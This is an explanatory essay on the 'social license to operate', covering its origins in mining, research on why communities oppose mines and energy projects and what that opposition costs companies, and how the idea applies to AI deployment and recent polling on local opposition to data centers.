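# Social license as a constraint on how fast AI developers can deploy automation

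## What a social license is and how it came to be applied to AI

A social license, or "social license to operate", is the continuing acceptance of a project or company by the people it affects. No authority issues it, and the people who give it can withdraw it. The phrase spread through the mining industry from the late 1990s, as companies with every permit they needed found that people living near a mine could still stop the work. Writers on business, energy and democracy have since applied it to artificial intelligence (AI), asking whether people who object to what AI developers are doing can slow them down. The question mainly concerns deployment, which means putting an AI system to use in the world rather than training it or using it only inside the company that made it. Much deployment is also automation, in which machines or software take over tasks that people were paid to do, so it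 affects many more people than those who live near a building site.

A company can hold a legal license, meaning a permit or approval from a public authority, without having a social license. Lacey, Parsons and Moffat (2012), in *Exploring the concept of a Social Licence to Operate*, interviewed 16 representatives of Australian mining companies and industry bodies. One said that "you can have all the legal right in the world" and still be unable to operate. Another had noticed regulators telling companies to settle matters with the community before applying for a permit, so the social license was becoming a condition of the legal one. Interviewees also acknowledged limits to the community's power. One company's representative recalled that residents were told "well, no not necessarily" when they asked whether they could tell the company to leave if a study of the project's social impacts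 found too many problems.

Corporate social responsibility is what a company does for society beyond its legal duties, such as paying for a clinic or cleaning up a river. A social license, by contrast, describes how other people judge the company, and good works do not guarantee a good judgment. Ho (2023), in *Social License and Nonmarket Strategies Based on Social Contract Theory*, points to evidence that good works backfire where some members of a community hold much more power than others. For instance, if a company's fund passes through a local elite, the rest of the village could turn against the company.

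A social license also differs from popularity in opinion polls. Polls tend to show that the general public favors wind power, but most of the public does not live near turbines, and people near a proposed wind farm often fight it. Renewable energy researchers call this mismatch the "social gap". Polls can also mislead in the other direction, since an industry can poll badly for years while nobody who dislikes it can withhold anything it needs. Vanclay (2026), in *Questioning the origin of the expression ‘social licence to operate’*, argues that open protest reveals the lack of a social license, but that the absence of protest does not mean people have granted one.

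Free, prior and informed consent is a stronger requirement than a social license. It means that indigenous peoples may agree to or refuse a project on their lands before it starts, with full information and without pressure. *'Free prior and informed consent', social complexity and the mining industry* (Owen and Kemp, 2014) places the principle's origins outside the mining industry's own discourse and connects it to human rights. An indigenous people has a claim to consent even if it has no power to obstruct the project, whereas a social license, as companies usually understand it, matters to them only if someone can act on its loss. Some writers blur this useful distinction by defining a social license as free, prior and informed consent, as noted in *Conceptualising social licence to operate* (Stuart, Bond and colleagues, 2023), a review of the competing definitions.

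### Where the phrase came from

Most accounts trace the term "social license" to Jim Cooney, an executive at the Canadian gold mining company Placer Dome, who used it at a meeting with World Bank officials in March 1997. The year before, waste from a Placer Dome mine in the Philippines had poured into a river and buried a village, and Americans answering a Roper poll had rated mining the worst of 24 industries, below tobacco. Mining companies were also moving into countries where they could not predict how they would be received. As Stuart and colleagues retell it, disputes between a mine and its neighbors had once drawn little outside attention, but better communications now let the neighbors damage a company's finances and reputation.

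Cooney did not coin the phrase. Vanclay searched for its source and found several people who had used it earlier. Henson Moore, the American paper industry leader who is the other person usually credited with it, wrote of a social license in October 1996, but told Vanclay in 2018 that he had not invented the phrase and could not recall where it came from. Three other uses date from earlier in 1996: a doctoral thesis by Florence Hamrick, who was writing about colleges; a speech by John Colligan of the oil company Shell; and remarks by Don Argus, head of National Australia Bank, who thought Australian banks' social license was tenuous. As Vanclay reads them, all three used the phrase as if it were already common, and none claimed to have invented it.

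Vanclay traced these uses back to a British inquiry into the future of the company, which the Royal Society of Arts ran from 1993 to 1995. Its final report uses "licence to operate" 14 times, plainly in the same sense but without the word "social". Mark Goyder, who directed the inquiry, remembered hearing the idea in 1992 from Bob Malpas, a former managing director of BP, who said it was often used in the extractive industries (mining, oil and gas). So the idea may have come from those industries after all, but earlier than the usual account says.

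Bankers and oil executives were talking about their social license before Cooney applied the term to mines, so extending it to an AI company is less of a stretch than it would be if the term had begun in mining. The phrase also came into use without an agreed definition. When a new chief executive at the Canadian forestry firm MacMillan Bloedel asked for a strategy to improve the company's "social licence", his managers looked for a definition and, as one of them put it, "could not find one, so we made one up". They defined it as meeting social expectations beyond what the law required.

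### The pyramid

Ian Thomson and Robert Boutilier, consultants to the mining industry, gave the term more structure in 2011. They defined a social license as the level of approval that a project, company or industry has from its stakeholders, the people and groups with an interest in it. They drew approval as a pyramid with four levels, where a company has to cross a threshold to move up from one level to the next.

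At the lowest level, people withhold the license or have withdrawn it. The first threshold is legitimacy, which requires people to think that the company follows local laws, customs and unwritten expectations. Above that threshold is acceptance, which may only mean tolerating the project. The second threshold is credibility. A company earns it by negotiating formally with the people affected and agreeing with them on who is responsible for what. It then gains their approval, meaning they now favor the project. The last threshold is trust, in the strict sense of a willingness to risk loss through somebody else's actions. Above it is what Thomson and Boutilier call psychological identification, where residents feel they are in some sense co-owners of the mine.

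Their main example is San Cristobal, a silver mine in the highlands of Bolivia. Boutilier and Thomson, who had worked there as community relations consultants, describe in their 2019 book on the mine how its foreign-owned operator earned a social license, lost it and regained it. The village had been a declining settlement of llama herders, who had bad memories of three earlier mines in the area. They said those mines had brought in outside workers and treated locals without respect. The new company won the villagers over at first. Then, while it was building the mine, a regional federation of peasant farmers campaigned against the project, and people in the host communities came to feel that the managers had deceived them.

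Boutilier and Thomson argue that the company had lost its legitimacy, the lowest of the three thresholds. But feeling deceived sounds more like a response to lost credibility, which is one threshold higher. If so, a company that seems to have misled people can fall several levels of the pyramid at once. San Cristobal later became one of the richest towns in its region, which presumably helped the company recover. The money also caused friction, because mine workers with steady wages began buying motorcycles that their neighbors could not afford.

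### Who can grant a license, and who uses the term

Despite its name, a social license has no single issuer. Almost every project has many stakeholders with different expectations, and Stuart and colleagues find no agreement on how many must accept a project or whose view should count when stakeholders disagree. The mining representatives in the study by Lacey and colleagues gave the most standing to the people living nearest, but also spoke of an "indirect" license that governments, citizens elsewhere and campaign groups could influence.

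A local refusal may have little effect on a company elsewhere, as the case of the Australian mining company BHP shows. In December 1996 its deputy chairman, Jerry Ellis, admitted that it had made a mistake with the communities along the Ok Tedi river in Papua New Guinea, where sediment from its mine had settled. He said that "we talked to them, but we hadn't listened to them carefully enough". The mistake had led to litigation and an out-of-court settlement. Yet BHP had also just won a license to mine diamonds in northern Canada, after a two-year public review in which people from the Ok Tedi region spoke against it. Vanclay reprints the newspaper report as an early use of the phrase "social license".

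Withdrawing a social license also requires power. As Stuart and colleagues point out, a person's rejection of a project has no effect on operations if they say nothing, or if they object loudly but have no means of affecting it. Poor, marginal or divided communities often cannot withdraw a license in any way that a company would notice. They lack leverage, the ability to impose a cost on a company or government by withholding something it needs. Where communities have leverage, the costs can be high enough to end a project.

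If a license counts only when losing it harms the company, companies have reason to treat it as one more risk to manage. Owen and Kemp (2013), in *Social licence and mining*, accuse mining companies of doing this. They reread *Breaking New Ground*, a landmark 2002 report on the future of mining, and found that stakeholders distrusted the industry and that it had taken up the idea of a social license to protect its own survival. They grant that the term raised the profile of social issues in a business dominated by industrial concerns. But a company that asks whether it has a social license is asking about a risk to itself, and Owen and Kemp think the term doesn't help anyone work out what the people nearby want from development or how to restore their lost confidence. Stuart and colleagues describe firms that claim a license by keeping the issues local and marginalizing dissent.

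A related charge is that the concept is too vague to be useful. Its defenders reply that a vague term can still name a real attitude, and that researchers can measure attitudes. Boutilier, Black and Thomson (2012) reported a survey tool that they had validated in Australia, Bolivia, Mexico and the United States. *A Measure of the Social License to Operate* (Boutilier, 2017) describes a version that years of testing had reduced to 12 statements with which stakeholders agree or disagree. The answers correlate closely with one another, and Boutilier checked the scores against qualitative estimates of how much of a license each project had. Vanclay also thinks the concept is valuable, but he considers it a metaphor and "certainly not something that should be measured".

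The surveys show that the term has real content, but they don't answer Owen and Kemp's complaint, which is about what companies do with the idea. The 2012 paper equates measuring the license with measuring the "socio-political risks and opportunities presented by stakeholders", which is risk management. When the question is how far the public can constrain a company, though, this selfish motive is not a serious drawback, because a company that cares about its social license only to avoid delay can still be influenced by the threat of delay.

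Gunster and Neubauer (2019) found in *(De)legitimating extractivism* that talk of social license also worked against the industry in the politics of Canadian oil pipelines. It helped express a widespread worry that companies had captured their regulators, and it affirmed the democratic rights of local communities. However, *The Normativity of Social Licence* argues that a community's approval is one factor in whether a practice ought to go ahead and cannot settle the question by itself.

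### From mines to AI

Early business writing on AI and social license was about software. MIT Sloan Management Review's *AI-at-Scale Hinges on Gaining a ‘Social License’* opens with Clearview AI, a company that had gathered more than 3 billion images from the internet and sold software that matched faces against them. After *The New York Times* reported on it in January 2020, many people called for a ban, and Twitter, YouTube and Facebook told the company to stop. Clearview offered its technology for contact tracing when the Covid-19 pandemic began, but anger over how it had obtained the images discouraged anyone from using it. The article's lesson is that people will not accept an AI application, however responsibly built, unless its makers have already earned their trust.

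Capasso and Umbrello (2023), in *Big Tech Corporations and AI*, then brought the mining concept into the academic ethics of AI. They worried that the largest technology companies were moving into public services, as when Amazon's voice assistant began giving health advice from Britain's National Health Service. They proposed the social license as a way for such companies to build trust and cooperation with researchers, public institutions and civil society.

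By 2026 the discussion had moved from software to data centers, which are buildings full of computers. The largest, called hyperscale, train and run AI models and can draw as much power as a city. Verhulst and Chwalisz (2026), in *Data Centres Need a Social License to Operate*, compare data centers with mines. Like a mine, a data center needs land, water and electricity, and neighbors willing to live beside it while most of the benefit goes elsewhere. Verhulst and Chwalisz, who both work on public participation in government, recommend citizens' assemblies, in which residents study a question, hear from experts and deliberate before making recommendations.

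The World Economic Forum had published a more businesslike version in March 2026. In *Why AI and data centre growth risks stalling without a social licence*, Oleszczuk and Greene-Dewasmes define a social license as informal public approval that helps an industry operate with legitimacy and long-term support. They tell developers to treat it as a prerequisite for building, and they describe communities as "stakeholders with leverage". Both articles argue by analogy. The analogy may hold, but neither article tests it.

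Oleszczuk and Greene-Dewasmes also quote Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, as saying that the industry must "earn the social permission to consume energy". What he told Larry Fink, the head of the investment firm BlackRock, at Davos on January 20, 2026 was a little different, and implied that the industry already has this permission and has to keep it. In the transcript that accompanies Digital Watch's *Conversation with Satya Nadella, CEO of Microsoft* (2026), he warns that "we will quickly lose even the social permission" to turn a scarce resource such as energy into tokens, the small units of text or other data that AI models process, if the tokens do not improve health, education, government and the competitiveness of businesses large and small.

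Nadella was arguing for spreading AI faster and more widely. Angelo (2026), covering the session for *Fortune*, placed his argument in the context of investors' fears that AI was a financial bubble. Nadella had already tied society's acceptance of AI to real-world results in a December 2025 blog post, as Storyboard18 reported. For the writers on mining, a social license depends on more than results. The people of San Cristobal fell out with the mine over its managers' conduct, not over whether the world had a use for silver. Fink also asked, in passing, whether the economic surplus Nadella was promising meant fewer workers. He then asked how AI would spread, and Nadella addressed the second question.

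### Three things people can withhold

AI developers need more than energy from other people. They need sites with land, water and power, which residents and local governments can refuse. They need cooperation in workplaces, because employers usually introduce the systems that replace or reshape jobs, and their staff can bargain over a system, work around it or strike. They also need permission from the public and its officials, who can restrict a use of AI wherever it runs. Research on mining mostly concerns sites, so it applies most directly to data centers. Its relevance to offices and legislatures is much less certain.

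People can withhold any one of these while granting the others. A county whose residents use chatbots every day may still turn away a data center, and nurses may reject a scheduling system that runs in a data center its host town welcomed. Refusing a site limits the developer's computing capacity, at least until it finds another site, but does not target any particular use of AI. Refusal in a workplace can keep a system out of one firm or occupation, but the developer can still use its computers to serve other customers. An official ban can cover a whole country, but someone with authority has to be willing to impose it.

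Public opposition and legal refusal sometimes work together. When residents object to data centers, a county may declare a moratorium, a temporary official halt to new approvals of a kind of project. A developer that had counted on getting a permit then cannot get one until the moratorium ends.

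## How opposition to mines and energy projects arises and what it costs

Research on mines and energy projects describes how a grievance can lead to a cancelled project. People object to something about the project and stop trusting the company. Some of them organize, and their actions delay the company or cost it money. The company then changes its plans, gives up or carries on regardless. The process can stop at any step. Most researchers have studied only one step each, in different places and with different methods, so the evidence for the whole process is weaker than the evidence for its parts.

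### What people object to

*Resistance to Mining. A Review* (Conde, 2017) draws on more than 200 articles, books and reports. It finds that communities oppose nearby mines because of pollution, but also because of a lack of say in how their area develops, a lack of compensation, and distrust of the company and the state. Some of the resulting movements want better compensation, which a company can pay. Others defend values that have little to do with money, and a larger payment probably won't satisfy them.

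A dispute can also be about more than its stated subject. Franks, Davis and colleagues (2014), in *Conflict translates environmental and social risk into business costs*, examined 50 prolonged or escalated conflicts between mining companies and communities. They distinguished the issues both sides presented as central from those that had damaged the relationship but had not necessarily set off the conflict. The central issues were most often environmental, especially pollution and competition for natural resources, followed by the lack of any chance to consent to the project at the outset and concerns about health and safety. The underlying issues were mostly social and economic: who got the benefits, how far the company's customs differed from the community's, and whether the company consulted people properly or at all. A company that fixes a water problem may therefore still face anger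 over these other issues.

Opposition to Minas Conga, a gold and copper project in northern Peru, was mainly about water. The owners planned to destroy or transform four mountain lagoons, two to supply the mine with water and two to hold its waste. Protests went on for months, and in November 2011 the owners suspended construction at the government's request.

Many communities worry about a mine without fighting it. Franks and colleagues found several things that turned worry into conflict. Some companies did not respond to people's concerns, or their engineers dismissed the concerns as unscientific. Some governments failed to mediate in a way people considered impartial. In other cases, organizations made people more aware of the risks and presented them in stark terms.

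The intensity of a conflict also depends on what people stand to lose. The *Journal of Management Studies* article *When environmental resources become a battleground* draws on 318 mining conflicts around the world. It links intense conflict to communities that depend heavily on natural resources for their survival, and to the involvement of governments, campaign groups and the wider public. Suburban residents may therefore oppose a data center that would be a nuisance less strongly than farmers would oppose a mine that could dry out their valley.

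### How a grievance becomes distrust

People will put up with more from a company they think treats them fairly. Procedural fairness is people's sense that they were heard and that the decision was made properly, whatever the outcome. Moffat and Zhang (2014), in *The paths to social licence to operate*, tested how much it matters by surveying residents of an Australian mining region over time. They used path analysis, which estimates the strength of each link in a proposed chain of attitudes. This method can show that the answers fit the proposed order, but it can't rule out every other order.

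In Moffat and Zhang's results, three things affected whether people accepted the mine: the damage it did to social infrastructure (the services and facilities a town shares), how good their contact with company staff had been, and how fairly they thought the staff had treated them. All three affected acceptance by changing how much people trusted the company, and people who trusted it less were less willing to accept the mine. If this is right, two towns with the same dust and traffic could reach opposite decisions because company staff treated residents better in one of them.

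In a master's thesis, *On granting a social license to operate*, Kleene (2020) tested the model at a mine in southern Portugal, using a 2017 survey of 403 residents, and found that it held there too. Kleene thought that Moffat and Zhang had measured a mine's effects too crudely, because their single scale from bad to good did not let a resident report both better roads and more expensive housing. When Kleene measured good and bad effects separately, the good ones had more influence.

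However, the Portuguese survey is weak evidence about conflict. Residents answered only once, so their answers cannot show whether trust came before acceptance or after it. They were also content with the mine, with an average acceptance of 8.2 out of 10, and about half said the company had never contacted them. A model that fits these residents may not describe what happens when a dispute begins.

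Good contact seems to matter outside mining too. *Measuring social licence* (Sinner, 2020) reports a survey on fish and shellfish farming in New Zealand in which the quality of contact strongly influenced whether people accepted a company. Cultural effects also predicted acceptance, but environmental, economic and social effects did not. The scores depended on who answered the survey, so a company could improve its measured social license by asking different people.

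Surveys like these can only show that certain attitudes go together, but an experiment can test whether information changes attitudes, because the researchers control who receives it. McCrea, Walton and Measham (2018), in *Stakeholder engagement processes for mining projects*, asked 1,221 people in regional Australia to imagine that a fictitious company, Nortor Mining Corporation, planned a mine near them. Each person read a randomly assigned version of a letter from the company. Some letters promised 200 to 400 lasting local jobs and wider benefits to the local economy. Others explained how the government would oversee the mine and how residents could take part in decisions. One version contained both and one contained neither. Participants then rated the project on scales from 1 to 7.

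| Average score (1 to 7) | Letter without jobs information | Letter with it | Letter without oversight and participation information | Letter with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the company | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| Acceptance of the mine | 4.2 | 4.3 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| Intention to oppose it | 3.5 | 3.6 | 3.7 | 3.5 |

The information on oversight and participation made a statistically significant difference to all three of these scores, while the jobs information made no significant difference to any of them. The jobs information led people to expect more benefits and a fairer share of them, but it did not make them any more willing to have the mine. Giving people both kinds of information had no additional effect.

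These effects are small, at two or three tenths of a point. McCrea and colleagues also acknowledge that the test may have favored the information on oversight, since the promised jobs were modest and the oversight was rather thorough. Their statistical model of the same answers points partly the other way, with the benefits people expected mattering more to acceptance than their view of how well the government and the company would run things. The two results are compatible, because a belief can strongly affect acceptance and still be hard to change with a letter. Money may still matter, but the experiment suggests that announcing benefits is a poor way to win people over and that a credible account of who will supervise the project works a little better.

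The letters on participation did not make people more eager to take part. People apparently liked knowing they could have a say, even if they did not plan to use it. A company could therefore be tempted to offer consultation just for show, though the experiment ended before anyone could learn whether Nortor kept its word.

People's existing beliefs also affected their answers. The 46% who thought the environment fragile rated the project less favorably on nearly everything. Acceptance was lower for coal seam gas than for iron ore, coal or the metals used in electronics. McCrea and colleagues also compared the iron ore results with an earlier survey of city dwellers and found people in the regions somewhat more favorable, the opposite of the "social gap" over wind farms.

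### How distrust becomes organized opposition

Participants in the Australian experiment said how likely they were to complain to acquaintances about the mine, discourage others from taking part, or resist it. Their answers describe intentions rather than actions. Answering required nothing of them, but actual opposition takes time, money and sometimes courage, and many people who dislike a project never act on it.

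To find out how often communities oppose projects, researchers have to study communities that didn't object as well as those that did. McAdam and Boudet (2012) did this for energy projects in the United States in *Putting Social Movements in their Place*. They chose 20 communities that companies had proposed as sites for major energy infrastructure, whether or not anyone there had objected. As McAdam recounts in *Movement Emergence and Success*, the federal government regarded all the projects as significant environmental risks and required a formal review of each, so residents had official grounds for alarm. Even so, opposition was very low overall.

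Research on protest exaggerates how common movements are and how much they achieve, because researchers look for movements to study and tend to pick the ones that won. McAdam and Boudet complain that a newcomer to the country who relied on this research would imagine American communities "awash in protest activity".

Residents may stay quiet partly because they do not judge a project on their own. Stuart and colleagues find that residents draw on what neighbors, the news media, regulators and courts tell them, and on their impression of what most people think. A resident who believes the rest of the town is in favor may keep an objection private, and neighbors may do the same. If a newspaper report or a court ruling then reveals how many people share the objection, opposition could appear very quickly in a place that had looked content, which would make opposition in quiet places hard to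 predict.

Franks and colleagues found that where people do organize against mines, they tend to start with campaigns and with complaints to companies, officials or courts, and turn to physical protest later. That leaves time for talks, but the 50 conflicts in their sample were severe. Half involved a blockade, 21 at least one death, and 17 damage to private property. *Civic Power in Mining Conflicts*, a 2025 working paper, finds that a conflict becomes much harder to resolve once it has led to large protests, lawsuits or violence. The paper also classes 62% of the conflict events in its data as moderately to highly polarized.

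Experience with earlier disputes does not seem to have made new ones rarer. *The Rise in Conflict Associated with Mining Operations* (Andrews, Elizalde and colleagues, 2017) describes a sharp rise in reported conflicts over 15 years, while companies were putting considerable effort into social responsibility and preventing conflict. Some of the rise could come from better reporting, but it still casts doubt on the idea that companies had learned how to win acceptance.

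### What opposition costs a company

Franks and colleagues also interviewed 45 people about what conflict costs. Most worked for mining, oil and gas companies, and the rest came from industry bodies, law firms, banks and research institutes. They most often mentioned the cost of production lost to delay. The largest costs came from projects that a company could not build, expand or sell. Companies most often overlooked the cost of their own senior staff's time.

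For a major mine that costs $3 billion to $5 billion to build, several interviewees estimated that delay costs roughly $20 million a week in net present value. Net present value is what future income is worth today, given that money received later is worth less than money received now. A delay pushes all the mine's income further into the future. If that income is worth $10 billion today and the company discounts future money at 10% a year, a week's delay costs it about $18 million, even if it eventually sells the same amount of metal.

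Franks and colleagues compared the $20 million figure with the public accounts of a Latin American mine, where a nine-month delay during construction in 2010 had added $750 million to the project's cost, or about $19 million a week. The match is only weak support for the estimate, because one number is the value lost when income arrives late and the other is an addition to the project's costs. Some interviewees also had an interest in large numbers. Several said that staff who deal with communities should learn the "language of costs" to make their case inside the company. The $20 million is best read as a plausible estimate for a very large mine under construction, not as a typical cost of protest.

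Smaller projects and those at an early stage lose much less. A company that is starting to explore for minerals loses around $10,000 for each day of delay, mostly in wages and the upkeep of its camp. Once it is drilling, the loss can reach $50,000 a day. In one case, a conflict shut down just a few power lines, which stopped an entire operation at a cost of $750,000 a day.

A company that abandons a project can lose far more than it would to a delay. The developers of the Esquel project in Argentina wrote off $379 million in 2006 and gave up reserves they had expected to be worth $1.33 billion. Opposition also takes up staff time, which is harder to price. One company assumed that a site manager would spend 5% of their time on risks from communities and other outside groups, but at a subsidiary in the Asia-Pacific region the actual figure was between 35% and 50%.

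The largest total comes from another company's internal review. It attributed more than $6 billion in costs over two years, a double-digit percentage of annual operating profits, to "nontechnical" risks. These included slow permits and national politics as well as local conflict, so opponents of the company's projects did not cause all of the costs.

Opposition can also change a project without stopping it. At Quellaveco, a copper project in southern Peru, farmers and townspeople feared for their water, and the conflict stalled investment. A newly elected regional government then arranged talks, and the company, Anglo American, agreed to take water from other sources and to restore the river's course after mining ended. These were concessions, which are the money, changed terms or promises a company gives to win or keep acceptance. The redesign raised the estimated cost from $3.3 billion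 to $5 billion, but it was probably better for the people who had objected than a delay followed by the original mine.

But a company can pay for conflict without changing anything. One project's construction budget included a 50% margin for delays caused by the community. Franks and colleagues warn that companies may become good at budgeting for conflict without addressing its causes. A community can then impose a cost and still have no influence, because the company has already decided to pay. In AI, the sums at stake may be large enough for a developer to treat delay as one more expense.

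### When opponents have the most power

The conflicts that ended in suspension or abandonment were concentrated in the periods when companies were assessing whether a mine was feasible and when they were building it. Franks and colleagues offer several reasons. A young project is smaller and easier to contest. Residents are feeling its effects for the first time, and large numbers of temporary workers may be arriving. Later, the company has spent its money, changes are expensive, revenue is coming in, and both the company and the government have more reason to defend the mine. Campaigners seem to know this, since they tend to mobilize around official reviews and final investment decisions.

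The timing of opposition affects both whether opponents win and what they get. Early conflict is more likely to make a company withdraw or redesign the project. In later conflicts, companies tend to adjust the design or add social programs, which compensate people for harm without reducing it. After an early withdrawal, the project may also go ahead somewhere else. A mining company cannot move an ore deposit, but it can develop a different one. Data centers are not tied to a deposit, so their developers should be able to relocate more easily after a refusal.

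Opponents gain further power when a public authority makes their refusal legally binding. In the Indian state of Orissa, a subsidiary of Vedanta Resources wanted to mine bauxite, the ore of aluminum, to supply a $1 billion refinery it had built nearby. People protested for years over indigenous rights, access to land and the environment. In 2010 the Indian government revoked the project's environmental permits, and Vedanta's share price fell by around 10%. The Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that the mine could proceed only if the local village councils supported it, and all 12 councils rejected it.

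The company abandoned the mine and a planned $1.5 billion expansion of the refinery. The refinery had to get its ore from elsewhere and sometimes shut down. The protests mattered a great deal, but a court had also given the councils a veto, which most communities near a mine do not have.

### How often opposition stops a project

Between a fifth and a third of projects that face resistance seem to be stopped or delayed. *Movements Shaping Climate Futures* (2020) maps 649 cases of resistance to fossil fuel and low-carbon energy projects, and reports that over a quarter of the projects were cancelled, suspended or delayed. Of the 50 conflicts that Franks and colleagues studied, 15 led to a project being suspended or abandoned. A report that the Gaia Foundation publicized, based on a global atlas of environmental conflicts, found that strong, well-organized communities had stopped one in five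 projects. It advised activists to start early, share information and join wider movements.

The three figures measure different outcomes, and a delay is much less serious than a cancellation. They also leave out projects that nobody resisted, so the share of all proposals that opposition stops depends on how many meet resistance. If opponents stop a quarter of the projects they resist, and half of all proposals meet resistance, then opposition stops one proposal in eight. If only one in ten meets resistance, it stops one in forty. McAdam and Boudet's results suggest that the lower number could be closer to the truth for American energy projects in the early 2000s, but their 20 communities are too few to give a reliable rate.

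Opponents did not necessarily cause every failure. A project that people protested against can also end because metal prices fall, lenders pull out or the company changes its mind. Stuart and colleagues point out that operations can stop for reasons unrelated to a social license. To separate the causes, researchers would have to compare resisted projects with similar ones that nobody resisted, and a catalog of conflicts does not allow that comparison.

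Counting stopped projects can also miss some of what opponents achieve. Marín's *Contesting Mineral Extraction for Transformation* mapped 36 mining conflicts in Argentina and Chile and found that resistance had often blocked projects or prompted legal reforms. A new law also affects mines that have faced no opposition, and it may last much longer than the protest that led to it.

*Movements Shaping Climate Futures* also reports that low-carbon projects, despite their benefits for the climate, caused as much conflict as fossil fuel projects. A project's benefit to the world at large does not seem to make people accept harm to themselves. If so, AI developers are unlikely to settle a dispute over a local water supply by promising advances in medicine or education.

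### Whether anyone can predict a lost license

Several of the people whom Franks and colleagues interviewed felt strongly that the causes and costs of conflict are predictable, which is easy to think after the fact. Observers cannot use social license to predict whether protesters will stop a mine if they judge whether the mine has that license only by whether it was stopped.

People often disagree about whether a project has a social license, even while it is under way. At Narrabri in Australia, the local council said that the gas company Santos had earned its license, while Justin Field, an independent member of parliament, argued that it had not. The University of Melbourne's *Social licence and unconventional gas* describes such rival claims as common and suggests that they can make a conflict worse. A prediction needs a measure taken before the outcome is known. Surveys of trust could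 supply one, but the survey research above measures only attitudes or intentions, and the studies of cost and cancellation begin after a conflict has broken out.

Studying only disputes leaves out the peaceful cases needed to test theories about what causes them. Suppose residents distrusted the company in all 50 conflicts a researcher studied, but distrusted it just as much in 500 places where nothing happened. The conflicts alone would make distrust look like a reliable warning, but a company that relied on it would be wrong ten times out of eleven. Many peaceful dealings are on record. *Civic Power in Mining Conflicts* counts 63,867 events in which communities, governments and companies tried to negotiate or reach agreement, more than the number of conflict events in the same data.

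A fair test would take every proposed project of a given kind, measure how much residents trust the company and how much power they have, and then track what happens to each project. Trust alone would probably predict acceptance fairly well but cancellation rather poorly, because cancellation also depends on organization, timing and the law.

If the findings on mines and energy projects carry over to AI, the following predictions should be true, though any of them could turn out to be false.

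1. Most data center proposals will meet no organized opposition, even where residents tell surveys that they dislike them. A count of all proposals that found organized opponents at most of them would refute this.
2. Of the data centers that do meet organized opposition, between a fifth and a third will end up cancelled, suspended or seriously delayed. A much higher share would suggest that communities have more power over AI developers than over mining companies.
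3. A credible say in the decision will reduce opposition more than a promise of jobs will. This fails if developers who offer only economic benefits meet no more resistance than those who also share decisions.
4. Opponents will stop many more data centers before they open than afterward.
5. Workers will resist an AI system less when their employer gives them a real say in how to introduce it, even if it changes their jobs just as much. This fails if resistance depends only on how many jobs are at risk.
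6. Distrust of AI companies will not slow deployment unless people can withhold a site, their cooperation or official permission. This fails if companies hold systems back merely because opinion polls have turned against them.

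## Why communities oppose data centers

In August 2025, Americans split almost evenly over having a data center near where they live, with about 43% saying they would support one and 42% saying they would oppose it. The pollster Heatmap Pro then repeated the question three times with the same wording. *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (NationofChange, 2026) reports the latest round, which surveyed 2,045 registered voters between August 8 and 13, 2026. Three-quarters of respondents said they would oppose a data center, and more than six in ten said they would oppose it strongly.

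Change Research (2026) also found that the share of voters against building data centers in their local area rose from 26% in March 2025 to 65% in April 2026. In Virginia, the leading state for data centers, 69% of voters said in 2023 that they would be comfortable with a new one in their community. The Spokesman-Review reported that support had since collapsed throughout the state, including in regions far from the hundreds of facilities outside Washington, D.C.

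Research on mines gave some reason to expect this shift, since residents can seem content until they learn how many of their neighbors privately object too. But most of the people who changed their minds about data centers had no project nearby. Their reasons matter to developers because a company can replace a noisy fan or renegotiate a power contract much more easily than it can make people like AI.

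### What the polls measure

Polls disagree about how many people object. In the same week as Heatmap Pro's latest round, the polling firm Public First asked 2,007 adults about a new data center in their community, and only 46% opposed it. That figure comes from *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026) by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that wants more data centers.

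The polls disagree partly because they differ in how many people take no side. More than a quarter of Public First's respondents neither supported nor opposed a data center. In a Gallup poll reported in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026), almost everyone either supported or opposed "construction of a data center in your area to support artificial intelligence".

Three more polls cover more of the year. Global Strategy Group polled voters for Climate Power, a clean energy campaign group (*Voters hesitant on data centers in their community generally*, 2026). Milltown Partners, a public affairs firm that advises leading AI labs, ran a poll that Axios covered in *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026). The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center published the results of a summer survey in *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply,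 Annenberg Survey Finds*. The last column of the table below excludes respondents who took no side.

| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Respondents | Support | Oppose | Opposed, of those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup (Jones) | March 2–18 | Adults | 27% | 71% | 72% |
| Global Strategy Group | April 9–19 | 1,003 registered voters | 35% | 44% | 56% |
| Milltown Partners (Axios) | May 10–20 | 6,872 registered voters | 38% | 34% | 47% |
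| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June 16–July 19 | 1,320 adult citizens | 14% | 61% | 81% |
| Public First (ITIF) | August 8–12 | 2,007 adults | 26% | 46% | 64% |

Only the Milltown poll found more support than opposition, and nearly half of its respondents also favored a moratorium on new data centers, while 16% opposed one. The interests of the pollster's clients may not explain the result, since ITIF has a similar interest and data centers came last of ten kinds of local development in its poll, well below a power plant.

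Pew Research Center surveyed 8,512 adults from January 20 to 26, 2026, about the effects of data centers (Gramlich, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026, *How Americans view data centers’ impact in key areas*). Far more people thought data centers were mostly bad than mostly good for the environment (39% to 4%), home energy costs (38% to 6%) and the quality of life nearby (30% to 6%). But more people thought they were mostly good than mostly bad for local jobs (25% to 15%) and local tax revenue (23% to 12%).

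A quarter of the people in the Pew survey had heard nothing about data centers. Those who had heard a lot were the most negative, and two-thirds of them said data centers are bad for energy costs. People may turn against data centers as they learn about them, or those who are already worried may read more about them.

### Jobs and tax revenue

A data center employs few people once it is running. Garimella (2026), in *Some thoughts on the AI data center backlash*, estimates that a campus the size of a shopping mall might need a few hundred technicians and security guards. He argues that towns put up with dirty factories because they needed the wages to survive, so a factory always had local defenders. Data centers have almost no local defenders beyond the people the industry pays.

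That may explain why nobody defends data centers, but not why people object to them, because much of the public expects data centers to create jobs. In November 2025 the polling firm YouGov asked 1,000 Americans about a large data center in their area. Nearly two-thirds thought it would create long-term jobs, according to *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026), from Harvard's Salata Institute. But respondents were lukewarm about having one, which scored 0.51 on a scale from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support).

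Jobs matter most to people who already favor data centers. In an April follow-up by Gallup, 55% of supporters named jobs as a reason. *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* (2026) reports a Verasight survey of 1,000 people in which 27% said jobs would be on their mind and 59% said higher energy or water prices would be. This fits the Australian experiment with letters from a fictitious mining company, in which promises of jobs raised people's expectations but did not make them more willing to accept the mine.

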